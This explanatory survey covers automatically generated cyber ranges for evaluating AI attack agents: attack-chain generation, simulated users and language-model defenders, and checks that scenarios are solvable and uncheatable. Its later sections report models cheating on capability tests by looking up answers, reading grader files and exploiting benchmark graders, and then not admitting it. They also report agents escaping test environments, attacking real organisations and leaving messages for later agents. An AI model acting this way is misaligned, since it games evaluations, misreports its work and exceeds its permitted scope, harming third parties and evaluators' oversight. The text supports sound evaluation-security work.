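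For the 77 failures in execution, the attacking agent received the diagnosis and tried again from where it had stopped. It completed 31 of these attacks, which brought the total to 120. To test whether extra time alone would have helped, Jiang and colleagues also gave the agent another 100 turns without any diagnosis, and it completed 14. So a little under half of the recovered networks would probably have passed with more time alone.

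Retrying cannot fix a real conflict, so RangeFactory discards the network and stores a description of the conflict, which the Composer uses when it builds the next batch. With these records, 8 of the 24 conflicts came up again in a later batch, compared with 21 without them. Those 8 may have recurred because some descriptions are too specific to match a similar conflict elsewhere. Each failed test takes 16.2 minutes, so learning this way takes little time, and it should become more useful as the library grows.

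On the remaining 46 networks, the agent failed twice and nobody identified a conflict. Some of these networks may be sound but too hard for this agent, and a different model later completed a few of the attacks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed. The accepted networks are therefore biased towards attacks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with a written guide. Generating very hard networks would require a stronger agent at this stage, or a more detailed guide.

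### Planning attacks from threat reports

AURORA, first described in 2024, builds much longer attacks from different material: reports of real intrusions and the documentation of attack tools. It plans an attack on an existing set of machines. Its developers applied it to 250 reports.

AURORA uses a language model to translate each documented technique into an action in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Its library contains 5,555 actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which become true afterwards. For example, "copy the stored passwords" might require administrator rights and produce a password, while "log in to the next machine" requires a password. A conventional search program called a classical planner, rather than the language model, then decides the order of the attack by looking for a sequence of actions that leads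 from the starting state to the goal. In this example, it has to put copying the passwords before logging in.

This division of work prevents the language model from inventing an impossible sequence, but the plan still depends on the model's translations. Varunsegar (2026), in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques*, rebuilt the process on a small scale with 16 techniques from a public library of attack tests. Checking the model's 808 extracted facts against the source files and test runs led to 89 corrections (11%). If a plan relied on ten such facts and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 31% of the time.

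Some facts needed to plan an attack are missing from the documentation. Varunsegar ran the same command twice over a network, with the same administrator's account and password. It failed the first time and succeeded the second, and the only difference was a Windows setting that by default limits what administrators can do when they log in remotely. A planner given only the fact that the attacker has administrator rights would produce the same plan in both cases, and that plan would pass every logical check but fail in the first case. RangeFactory calls this kind of requirement a runtime dependency and, like Varunsegar, discovers it by running the attack.

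In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AURORA's published attacks for ten reports in the Windows environment that AURORA's developers supply. The attacks had 24.7 steps on average, and 60.7% of the steps succeeded. No attack ran in full, and the best completed two thirds of its steps. Some steps need a person to act, for example by placing a file on a server. When a command fails, AURORA continues with the next one, so later steps may run without the conditions that the plan was meant to create.

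AURORA's attacks also resemble the original intrusions only loosely. The reports identify the attackers' methods by number in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. On average, about 28% of the techniques in an AURORA attack appeared in the corresponding report, and about 24% of the techniques in the report appeared in the attack.

Choi and colleagues built their own system, in which a language model writes the commands from scratch and revises those that fail, taking the type of error into account. On the same ten reports, only 32.9% of its commands worked at first, about half of AURORA's rate, presumably because AURORA uses commands that people have already tested. After up to three rounds of revision, 65.2% worked. In a larger test on 11 Korean reports, the model corrected 61% of the failures caused by a missing file or address, which were the easiest to fix, but only 27% of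 those caused by missing privileges or by an earlier step that had failed. In one attack, the command meant to give the attacker a channel into the web server failed, and so did every later command that used the channel.

The success rates of Choi and colleagues' system may be too high, because the researchers instruct the model to write a stand-in command, such as one that prints a message, when the real action is impossible. A stand-in can run without error while doing nothing to the target. RangeFactory's hidden objectives keep stand-ins from counting as successes, because the agent must retrieve the marker.

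*Bounty Hunter* (2025), which describes another system for imitating attackers, concludes that a planner that finishes before the attack starts is unsuitable, because imitating an attacker involves both planning and acting. AURORA's results support this for long attacks. RangeFactory also plans in advance, but it uses the plan only to choose which networks to build, and then relies on an agent that can react when something goes wrong.

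AURORA is better than RangeFactory for testing whether a company's monitoring notices a long and varied series of actions, because even a partly successful attack leaves traces to detect. A tester measuring how far an AI attacker can get needs to know that the last machine is reachable, and only RangeFactory's method establishes that. A generator could in principle combine the two by using AURORA's planner to decide what an intruder does between one compromised machine and the next, then running the complete attack as RangeFactory does.

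### Three machines in a row

All of RangeFactory's tested chains run in a straight line through three layers, with exactly one vulnerable machine in each, and come from only five templates. An attacker never has to choose between two promising routes or combine information from separate parts of the network. A model trained on these networks could learn to stop searching a layer after finding one flaw, which would be a mistake in a real company's network.

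The format can describe longer and branching chains, but longer chains would probably fail more often. The first exploit runs from outside, much as it did in the laboratory, so most failures presumably occur at the second and third machines. If the exploits on those two machines succeed independently and with equal probability, a 62.4% success rate for the whole chain implies about 79% for each. A ten-machine chain has nine such steps and would then succeed about 12% of the time, so the generator would need eight or nine candidates for each network it kept. That is affordable at the present cost per test, although each test would take longer.

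The choice of flaws and machines also limits the collection. Every flaw is a public CVE, so a model may know it from training. The machines are Linux containers, so there are no Windows domains, which many companies use to manage accounts. The collection also has no cloud systems for controlling access. If a new flaw has effects that the existing checks don't cover, a person has to write a new check. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim that the collection represents company networks in general.

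## Adding defenders, users and background activity

Most generated networks have no simulated users or defenders. A real online shop has customers who place orders, staff who read email, software that raises alerts, and perhaps someone who responds to those alerts. If one of the generators described so far built the online shop, it would have none of these, and nobody would notice an intruder scanning every host.

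### What people change for an attacker

Users give an attacker extra ways in, because some attacks work only if somebody opens a message or visits a page. Their activity also makes the attacker harder to spot, since without it nearly every unusual log entry comes from the attacker. Monitoring means that a careless attacker can be detected, for example by the failed logins from guessing a thousand passwords. A defender who responds can change a password or a firewall rule during the attack, so a working reference attack no longer proves that the attacker can reach the goal.

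Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured some of these effects on a network of 37 virtual machines. In 134 two-hour episodes, an automated attack program called Lore tried to take over machines. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other subnetworks, and was penalized both for machines that Lore controlled and for machines that the defender itself had disabled. In some episodes, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops.

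The simulated staff roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step for each kind of attack step. When Lore headed straight for the payroll server, the total costs of the three automated defenders rose by 80% to 109%, mostly because they disabled healthy machines. The attack itself also cost one defender more, 1,435 instead of 816, perhaps because the defender was handling false alarms while Lore advanced.

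Three people defending against the same attacker, with the staff present, had an average total cost of 2,956, compared with 5,812 for the best automated defender. Doing nothing had a slightly lower total cost, 2,883, because this attacker took few valuable machines and disabling a machine added heavily to the total. Against a version of Lore that explored more widely, the total cost was 10,875 for doing nothing, 8,597 for the best automated defender and 2,875 for two human operators.

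Two of the automated defenders were trained in a simulator, so the experiment also tests the common approach of training in simulation and evaluating on real software. The defender trained with occasional false and missing alerts had a cost of 5,812, less than half that of the one trained without them. Simulated networks for training defenders should therefore include false alerts.

### Generating the background

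People have generated background activity for longer than they have generated most other parts of a scenario, because anyone testing an intrusion detector needs ordinary traffic to count its false alarms. *LARIAT* (Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues, 2002) describes a system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that generated such traffic automatically. The user chose a profile, which set the mix of services and the expected number of sessions in each 15-minute interval of the day. The laboratory derived its profiles from traffic recorded at a US military base.

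Within each session, LARIAT used a probabilistic model to select the simulated user's actions, with separate models for managers, programmers, secretaries and system administrators. It added random delays to imitate typing. It also ran attacks, checked whether they had worked, and reset the machines afterwards. If one step of an attack failed, LARIAT skipped any later steps that depended on it. AURORA, the much newer attack planner, does not do this.

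The Kyoushi testbed, from the Austrian Institute of Technology, varies the network as well as the traffic. A 2021 thesis, *Qualitätsverbesserung der Labels*, introduced it as a framework for generating log data and marking the entries that come from an attack. *Maintainable log datasets for evaluation of intrusion detection* describes simulated employees controlled by state machines, which are sets of activities with rules for moving from one to another. An employee might read an email, open a shared file, then log off.

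The testbed's designers leave some parameters open, so a program can fill them in differently and produce any number of versions. The published collection has eight, all based on one basic design. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *AIT Log Data Set*, each represents a small company and ran for four to six days, and they differ in the number of servers and employees and in how the attack was carried out.

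Newer tools give designers finer control over simulated users. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) presents Droids, in which a settings file determines how often a user acts, which services they use and how irregular their timing is. The same components can also drive a slow, cautious attacker. Because they then produce both user and attacker activity, a defender should not be able to recognise the attack just by the software that produced it. The simulator in *ACTING* (2026) instead follows a timetable of each user's actions, which makes runs easy to repeat but has to be written by someone. Trainers can change the timetable during an exercise.

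In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated users produce realistic traffic. They trained a neural network on a university's connection records to distinguish devices that people use, such as laptops, from automatic ones, such as thermostats, and it was right over 90% of the time. The network found clearly non-human patterns in traffic from a widely used simulator, the Human Plugin for the attack tool Caldera, and new settings based on those findings made the traffic more convincing. The test is lenient, however, because traffic can look more like a laptop's than a thermostat's and still differ from a real employee's.

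### Scripted attacks that look human

Scripted attackers can also leave traces that reveal they are scripted. Tools such as Caldera usually install a helper program on the target, and its activity shows up in the logs. *AttackMate* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works through ordinary login sessions, types into programs and pauses between commands. The paper compares the logs from three short attacks, each run with both tools.

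Caldera altered files with a single editing command, so the logs contained the injected code. AttackMate opened the file in a text editor, and the logs showed only the names of the editor and the file. When Caldera moved to another machine, it either opened a new connection for every command or ran commands less than a tenth of a second apart, faster than anyone could type them.

AttackMate leaves fewer signs of automation, but the comparison does not show that its logs match those of human attackers, because the researchers did not record humans carrying out the same attacks. They judged for themselves what a person would do, and they leave realistic timing to whoever writes the script. The evidence for Lore is more direct. Landauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study which suggests that participants in an exercise could not distinguish Lore's attacks from those of human teams.

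Human-like logs matter most for training and testing defenders. A test of an AI attacker doesn't need them, because it measures the AI's own behaviour.

### Language models as defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added defenders that are themselves language models. They first tested attacking models on three kinds of undefended range. In two commercial training labs, Anthropic's Claude models captured all 5 flags in the smaller lab and 14 of 27 in the larger. On eight MHBench networks, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%). It also took over two professional exercise networks from the company CYBER RANGES.

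Customers cannot add a defender to the training labs, so the defended experiments used only two MHBench networks and the two professional ones. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

On MHBench, the researchers tried one defender at a chokepoint (a host on an important path through the network), a separate defender on every host, and one central defender with full control of all hosts. Sessions lasted an hour. On the professional networks, the defender had a map, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start.

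| Network and defence | Attacker alone | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts, chokepoint | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| MHBench, 6 hosts, every host or central | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| MHBench, 30 hosts, three chokepoints tried | 20 of 30 flags | 18, 20, 21 | 18, 20, 20 |
| MHBench, 30 hosts, every host or central | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Professional, one company | 11 of 13 hosts | 6 | 11 |
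| Professional, two organisations | 16 hosts | 0 | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range excludes the weaker defences. The attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags against a single defender at a chokepoint, and defending with alias2-mini did not reduce the number of hosts lost on the company network. In the 55% case, the attacker took 6 hosts, compared with 11 when unopposed, and still gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts.

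The results also seem to rest on one session for each defended setting. An earlier undefended session on the company network also ended with 6 hosts, after some workstations crashed, so the fall from 11 to 6 could be chance. The evidence is better that the defender slowed the attack, which took 12 hours instead of 4. As the defender, Opus 4.6 changed every account password but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, which had recorded the defender's commands, and read one of the new passwords.

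On the network with two organisations and no defender, the attacker took 16 hosts in about 48 hours over several sessions. The researchers ended the two defended sessions after about 7 and 5 hours, so a fairer comparison is the first undefended session, in which the attacker took 3 hosts in about 4 hours. The defender alias2-mini also lost no hosts, although it put its firewall rules on its own machine and never detected the attack. Strong passwords already on the network probably explain much of that result.

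### Winning by switching everything off

Both models achieved their perfect defences on the larger MHBench network by blocking incoming connections on every machine, which made all the servers unreachable. The score did not measure this loss of service, which does the defender no harm on a range without users. In the online shop, the same defence would stop all sales, and the defender would lose points.

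In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, AI attackers and defenders competed on 23 small battlegrounds. Defenders succeeded at patching more often than attackers got in, but the difference was not significant once defenders also had to keep services available. Simulated users could help enforce this requirement on a generated network, because their failed orders and unread emails would show what the defender had broken.

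### Whether defended ranges stay hard

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain difficult as models improve, because a better model makes a better defender as well as a better attacker. Their experiments cannot test this, since only one model attacked a defended network, and some of their results are evidence against it. As an attacker on MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags, but as a defender it did as well as Opus 4.6. A model can be far better at defence than at attack, so the two abilities may not improve at the same rate. If defenders become too strong, every attacker will score zero, and the range will be as useless for comparing attackers as one that they all solve.

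If the two abilities do improve together, the score can hide the improvement. Suppose that, as in chess ratings, an attacker with skill *a* beats a defender with skill *d* with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *d*))).

When the attacker and defender are equally skilled, the attacker wins half the time. If both skills rise by 3, the attacker still wins half the time, even though it would now beat the old defender in 95% of attempts. Someone tracking the danger from AI attackers would want to know about that improvement, and can measure it by running each new attacker against the same set of old defenders.

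Defenders' scores also depend heavily on which attacker they face. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examined a widely used simulated benchmark in which defenders face a scripted attacker. KEEP, a published defender, scored −187 against the standard attacker and −1,116 against one that gained control faster and concentrated on causing damage.

Scores also vary by chance. Two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same set of episodes, while fewer than 5 points separated the top two entries on the official leaderboard. Rice and colleagues checked five published comparison tables and found that none gave enough detail about the defender's version, the random sampling, the scoring criterion and the attacker to make its numbers comparable.

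### Leaderboards for attackers and defenders

*Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* (Adiga, 2026), from the Carnegie Mellon group behind Incalmo, proposes having autonomous attackers compete against autonomous defenders on realistic networks. *The Cyber Autonomy Arena*, by Singer, Adiga and colleagues, outlines a common way to describe attackers and defenders, software modules that work on different networks, and a framework for specifying new networks, because creating them is "long and arduous". In early results, defenders based on language models were able to thwart attackers that were also based on them.

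A leaderboard of this type could compare many combinations of attacker, defender and network, which a single match cannot, but the number of sessions grows quickly. Testing ten attackers against ten defenders on 40 networks, with five runs of each combination, would require 20,000 sessions. At 75 minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours of range time.

Human opponents adapt well but could never play as many matches as automated ones. Anthropic has entered Claude in competitions where it defends a network against a human team, and Claude placed 10th of 28 in an eight-hour qualifier in February 2025. Such events are useful as occasional checks on results from automated opponents.

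### How much of this exists at scale

Defenders can already be added to large numbers of simulated networks, because Skandylas and Asplund's simulator includes a defender and accepts any network their generator produces. Emulation is far from that scale. Kyoushi's published collection has eight testbeds. Nyberg and colleagues used one network and varied it by removing up to three machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose four existing networks and set up the defenders for each.

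Model fees are not the main obstacle. On the 30-host MHBench network, a central Opus 4.6 defender cost $1.31 per session, so a thousand similar sessions would cost about $1,300, plus the attacker's fees. Putting a defender on every host cost $63 per session, or about $63,000 for a thousand sessions.

It is harder to give each generated company staff whose work fits its network, and to test whether they can still do that work. A generator already has much of the information needed, because it sets which host runs the shop, which host stores the orders and which connections are allowed. It could use the same specification to write the employees' routines and the checks on the defender, but none of these projects has yet done so for hundreds of emulated networks.

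## Checking that a scenario works and cannot be cheated

A generated scenario may have no working solution, so every attacker scores zero. It may also have an easier solution than the designer intended, which inflates attackers' scores. A thousand networks are too many to inspect by hand, so a generator needs automatic checks for both faults. The table shows eight checks applied to the online shop, in roughly the order a generator would run them.

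| Check | A fault that it catches | A fault that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The network builds | An installation file for the web server is missing | The web server starts, but the shop's pages do not load |
| Services answer | The pages do not load | The database password is missing from the application server |
| A reference attack reaches a hidden goal | The missing password | The attack gets in through a flaw that the generator has no record of |
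| The same attack fails on a patched copy | The unrecorded flaw | The web server can connect directly to the database |
| No shorter route exists | The direct connection | A set-up file on the web server contains the marked customer record |
| No answer is exposed | The copied record | A password that the last attacker changed is still in place |
| The network resets identically | The changed password | The last attacker opened an account on an outside website |
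| The network is isolated | Traffic to the outside website | An unknown flaw in the isolation software |

Isolation comes last in the table, but it must already be in place at the third check, when an agent first attacks the network.

### From a running network to a working attack

RangeFactory confirms that the machines are running and can reach each other as planned. It also checks the written guide to the attack, for example to make sure that no step needs a download from outside. If a machine fails to start, RangeFactory deploys the network again instead of counting a failed attack, because otherwise a full disk on the test computer could make a sound scenario look unsolvable.

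An agent attacks the network only after that. The program that judges success checks which hidden objectives the agent reached, in what order, and which account it used for each.

In RangeFactory's 200-network test, 190 networks deployed properly, but 70 of those had no demonstrated attack. Deployment checks alone would have admitted all 190. If the 70 were impossible to solve, a perfect attacker would score only 63% on the collection, and a model that could solve half of the other 120 would score 32%, so readers would blame the models for faults in the networks.

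Jiang and colleagues also audited a random sample of 150 accepted networks. In 146 of them (97.3%), the flaw had the same effect as in the original software. In 142 (94.7%), the access the flaw required and the capabilities it gave matched the labels in the library. At those rates, about 31 of the 1,148 accepted networks contain a flaw that behaves differently from the original, and about 61 have a wrong label.

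The agent had already completed an attack on every audited network, so in four cases it reached its goal even though the flaw did not behave as recorded, perhaps by exploiting something else. A wrong label is less serious for that network, where the attack still works, but it can break later attack chains that use the same flaw.

### Keeping only what a model can solve

Because RangeFactory rejects every network that its validating agent fails to solve, the hardest sound networks are the most likely to disappear.

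Suppose a generator produces 1,000 sound networks, of which 500 are easy, 300 moderate and 200 hard. If the agent solves 90% of the easy ones, 50% of the moderate ones and 5% of the hard ones, the generator keeps 450, 150 and 10. The share of hard networks falls from 20% to less than 2%, and giving the agent three attempts at each network would raise it only to about 4%. That is a serious bias in a collection meant for testing models stronger than the one used to select it.

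To estimate how many working networks RangeFactory had rejected, Jiang and colleagues had a second model, Kimi-K3, attack 150 of the networks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed to solve. With the same guides, tools and limits, Kimi-K3 solved 12 (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 13.5%). At that rate, it would solve about 55 of the 692 rejected networks. The experiment can't show whether those 12 needed a better model or just another attempt. Some of the other 138 may also be solvable.

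The guides reduce the bias. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed every accepted network with a guide. Without one, it completed only 36.2% of them, even though the researchers told it which flaw each target had, so the accepted networks are still difficult for the model that selected them.

A generator could set rejected networks aside and accept one as soon as any later model completes it. It could also avoid relying on a model by guaranteeing in advance that a route exists, as the lock-and-key method does, but that guarantee holds only if the real software behaves as recorded.

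### Attacking a patched copy

A successful attack doesn't show which weakness made it succeed. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a program to test software for flaws. The program crashes because of its own bug, and the grader, which checks only for a crash, credits the agent with finding a vulnerability. Repeating the test on a repaired version of the software would reveal the mistake, because the program would crash again.

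SEC-bench and CVE-Factory already make this comparison for single programs. A network with several flaws needs a separate copy for each flaw, with only that flaw patched. In the shop, the generator patches only the application server and replays the reference attack, which should take over the web server and then stop. If the attack continues, it did not depend on the recorded flaw in the application server. The generator then repeats the test for the web server and the database. Patching every machine at once would stop the attack at the web server, so the test would not show whether the attack depends on the other two flaws.

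RangeFactory's acceptance rule does not include this test, but adding it would be practical. RangeFactory has 287 chains with three flaws each, so testing one network per chain would require 861 extra attacks. At 16.2 minutes each, they would take about 232 hours if run one at a time, or about 12 hours with 20 running in parallel.

As with single programs, the generator has to confirm that the patched version still works, which here means that customers can place orders. Some weaknesses are not software flaws. "Patching" a leaked password, for example, means deleting it. The test covers only the reference attack, so it could miss a different attack that reaches the database without using any of the three flaws.

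### Why one successful attack proves so little

To rule out unintended solutions, someone would have to show that every attack other than the reference attack fails, and there are too many to try.

A program can check the connections by trying to connect from each machine to every other and comparing the results with the firewall rules. A network of 50 hosts has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, which a computer can easily test. Such a test would probably have caught the router misconfiguration that let models skip the outer hosts of AISI's Zero Energy range. A program can also use the recorded flaws to calculate everything an attacker could reach after each compromise, and look for an attack chain shorter than the planned one. But it cannot find routes through unrecorded flaws.

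An agent might find unintended routes, and the patched copies of a scenario are a good place to look for them. In the shop scenario, patching the application server should remove every route to the database, so an agent that still retrieves the marked record has found another way in. If an agent fails in 30 independent attempts, its chance of success on any one attempt is probably below 10%, though a stronger agent could still succeed.

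Abdelnabi and colleagues propose setting a budget for this kind of search. If an agent told to cheat cannot compromise the test after spending, say, $10,000, the evaluator treats the test as secure. At that budget for each network, searching a thousand networks would cost $10 million. Searching RangeFactory's five templates instead would cost $50,000 and could expose faults that many networks share, but not a fault in a single network, such as a stray file.

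Evaluators can also check how an agent reached the goal. In TarantuBench, the collection of 10,000 generated web applications, each application reveals its flag only after the agent has passed milestones specific to the intended exploit. The grading software also compares the agent's web requests with the expected type of attack and order of steps, though this comparison is deliberately loose. TarantuBench's developer acknowledges that neither method proves that the agent used the intended technique, and doubts that any system can provably detect all cheating. RangeFactory's ordered objectives serve a similar purpose, since an agent that skipped the second machine would miss that machine's marker, but they do not show how the agent got each marker.

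Some unintended solutions involve real skill. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in the shop's web server has done what a capable intruder would do. An agent that finds the marked record in a forgotten set-up file has shown much less skill. An evaluator testing whether the model can break in should count the first as a success, but one measuring how well it carries out a three-step attack should not.

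### Exposed answers

The simplest check for exposed answers is to search everything the agent can read at the start for the flag or the marked record. This search can miss compressed or encoded copies, so it helps to keep the answers off the range. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a known vulnerability is exploitable, keeps its labels outside the container and removes the software's version history, which might show a later fix.

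A generator can also create a new random flag for each run, which makes flags published online useless, though not published solutions.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend planting canaries, which are random values in places where an agent solving the task as intended has no reason to look. If a canary from the grading system's files appears in an agent's answer, the evaluator knows that the agent accessed those files and can discard the score. Canaries are easy to add to thousands of networks, but they cannot catch an agent that reads the files without repeating the value.

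### How often models cheat

In July 2026, AISI published the rates at which five models tried to cheat, without being prompted to, on its capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to take a shortcut. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an automated monitor found attempts in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview.

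The figures include failed attempts, so they do not show how much cheating raised scores. They are also lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how cheating affects scores. They gave 22 models web search and tested them on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, whose solutions are public. Each model attempted the puzzles once with no instructions about cheating, once after being told to solve them legitimately, and once with a detailed list of banned actions and a warning of automatic failure.

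| Instruction | Average rate of attempted cheating | Puzzles passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 132 |
| Solve legitimately | 18.6% | 204 | 174 |
| Detailed ban and warning | 8.5% | 185 | 174 |

The middle row leaves out one model that mostly stopped without trying. With no instruction, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, so the paper's title is a slight exaggeration. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, solved nothing in that condition. Looking up the answer inflates the score, even if one could argue that it isn't cheating when an agent has a search tool and no rule against it.

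Instructions and task design may explain much of why AISI's rates are lower, since AISI's tasks have explicit rules. For each of the three models that both groups tested, AISI's rate falls between the other group's rates with no instruction and with the detailed ban. GPT-5.4, for example, attempted to cheat on 56.5% of the puzzles with no instruction and 8.7% with the ban, compared with 14.1% in AISI's tests.

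Discarding the cheated passes can also give an unfair score, because it can underestimate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles when given no instruction about cheating, but only 8 of those passes were legitimate. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating, so it had apparently been cheating on puzzles it could solve properly. The exact numbers are uncertain because each puzzle was run only once, but the total number of legitimate solutions across all the models also rose. An evaluator who finds a shortcut should therefore close it and run the test again.

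Instructions alone do not prevent cheating. Even with the detailed ban, eight models got passes by cheating, and the attempts shifted from web searches towards reading files in the models' own test environment.

Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't work either. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often gave no warning. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the prohibited action in 87% of its cheating cases. Kouremetis and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts, but it missed signs of cheating in those longer than 100 messages. They added a search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

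### Auditing a test before using it

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an agent that looks for loopholes in a benchmark before it is used to test models. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code and finds where the grader relies on something the tested agent can change. It then writes a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

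BenchJack found 219 flaws in 10 popular benchmarks for software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and command-line work. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. In SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems, an agent could submit a settings file that changed every test result to a pass.

Wang and colleagues then alternated between attacking the benchmarks and repairing them. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of the four had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. A stronger attacker might find loopholes that BenchJack missed, and validating a network with a single model has the same weakness.

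None of these benchmarks was a cyber range. A range that grades on a separate machine, by comparing the agent's answer with a secret string, avoids some of the flaws, such as a grader that runs code written by the agent. It is still vulnerable if the agent can already access the answer or has unnecessary permissions. Generated networks usually share their grading software, so a single flaw can spoil thousands of scenarios, though repairing it can fix them all.

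BenchJack can find loopholes but cannot detect whether a particular agent used one. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one agent worked out the answer from the supplied data and another downloaded it from a public website. Both received full marks. Like BenchJack, the paper's system searches the task files for loopholes before a run, but it also collects evidence from the test system during the run, such as which files reached the grader.

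To test BenchShield, people labelled 456 of more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. BenchShield identified 77% to 100% of the known exploits from the task files alone, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack. It was 96% accurate in judging whether an agent had cheated, whereas a detector that read only the transcript was 36% accurate. Agents cheated in 69% of the labelled runs, but this is not a general cheating rate because the sample includes cheating that researchers deliberately provoked.

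Zheng and colleagues also examined six standard ways of isolating an agent from the grader. Putting the grader in a separate environment removed most of the loopholes in four of their seven categories. None of the six methods helped when a grader awarded credit after an error or when the test for success was too weak. For example, isolation would not fix the shop's grader if it accepted any customer record instead of the marked one.

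### Starting every run from the same state

An attacker changes passwords, leaves files behind and may disable a firewall. If those changes remain when the next run starts, the next attacker faces a different network, perhaps an easier one. The runs are then not independent, so the variance formula given earlier overstates the precision of the average score.

The usual remedy is to destroy the machines after each run and rebuild them from saved copies. *VEX-Bench* does this to give every run an identical environment. A generator can check the reset by comparing the files and settings before and after, then replaying the reference attack. If a scenario is meant to change its addresses or passwords between runs, saving the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, lets others recreate each version.

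Rebuilding the machines in a range does not undo changes that agents made outside it. During an AISI test in July 2026, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Runs can therefore be independent only if the range is reset and the agents are isolated from the outside world.

### Keeping agents inside the range

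Isolating the test environment protects other people as well as the score. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models left a test environment in July 2026 and obtained the answers to a benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues had argued in May that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it, because otherwise attacking the test may be easier for the agent than doing the task.

In the AISI test, agents took actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). The agents had not broken out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had stopped the agent.

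Broken scenarios may make this behaviour more likely. In some of the runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. In a separate AISI test, a model given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Some agents in the July test misbehaved even with the right instructions, so faulty tasks are not the whole explanation. Still, this is another reason to check that every scenario can be solved, because a generator that skips the reference attack could give agents hundreds of impossible tasks.

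Generated scenarios also carry the risk that an invented name matches a real one. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, describes one of its tests, in which a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain. Irregular had checked the name but missed the match. Internet access was on by mistake, and in a few runs models attacked the real site. If 1% of invented names matched a real domain, a thousand generated companies would include about ten matches.

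Generators can reduce this risk by using reserved domain endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register. Blocking outside traffic would still be necessary, because in one of Irregular's runs a model went to a different site with a similar name.

### What evaluators now require

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default. Someone has to justify it for each evaluation, and the range must restrict which outside services an agent can reach. AISI also requires monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until these changes were in place. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume.

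Irregular points out that restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. An evaluator can recover some realism by putting common tools and documentation on a machine inside the range. The test would still not measure what an agent could achieve only through a live outside service, but that seems acceptable for most generated networks.

Monitoring is difficult because a cyber test is supposed to contain attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything the agent does, including permitted actions. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have at least a 90% chance of showing no incidents. Evaluators therefore need a monitor that checks the agent's actions against each scenario's limits. The generator can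 supply those limits because it already has a list of the permitted hosts and connections.

AI developers are also reconsidering what they ask of outside testers. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) said in August that it would review how it agrees on a test's scope, approves internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, login details and monitoring. It will also review when testers must stop and whom they must notify.

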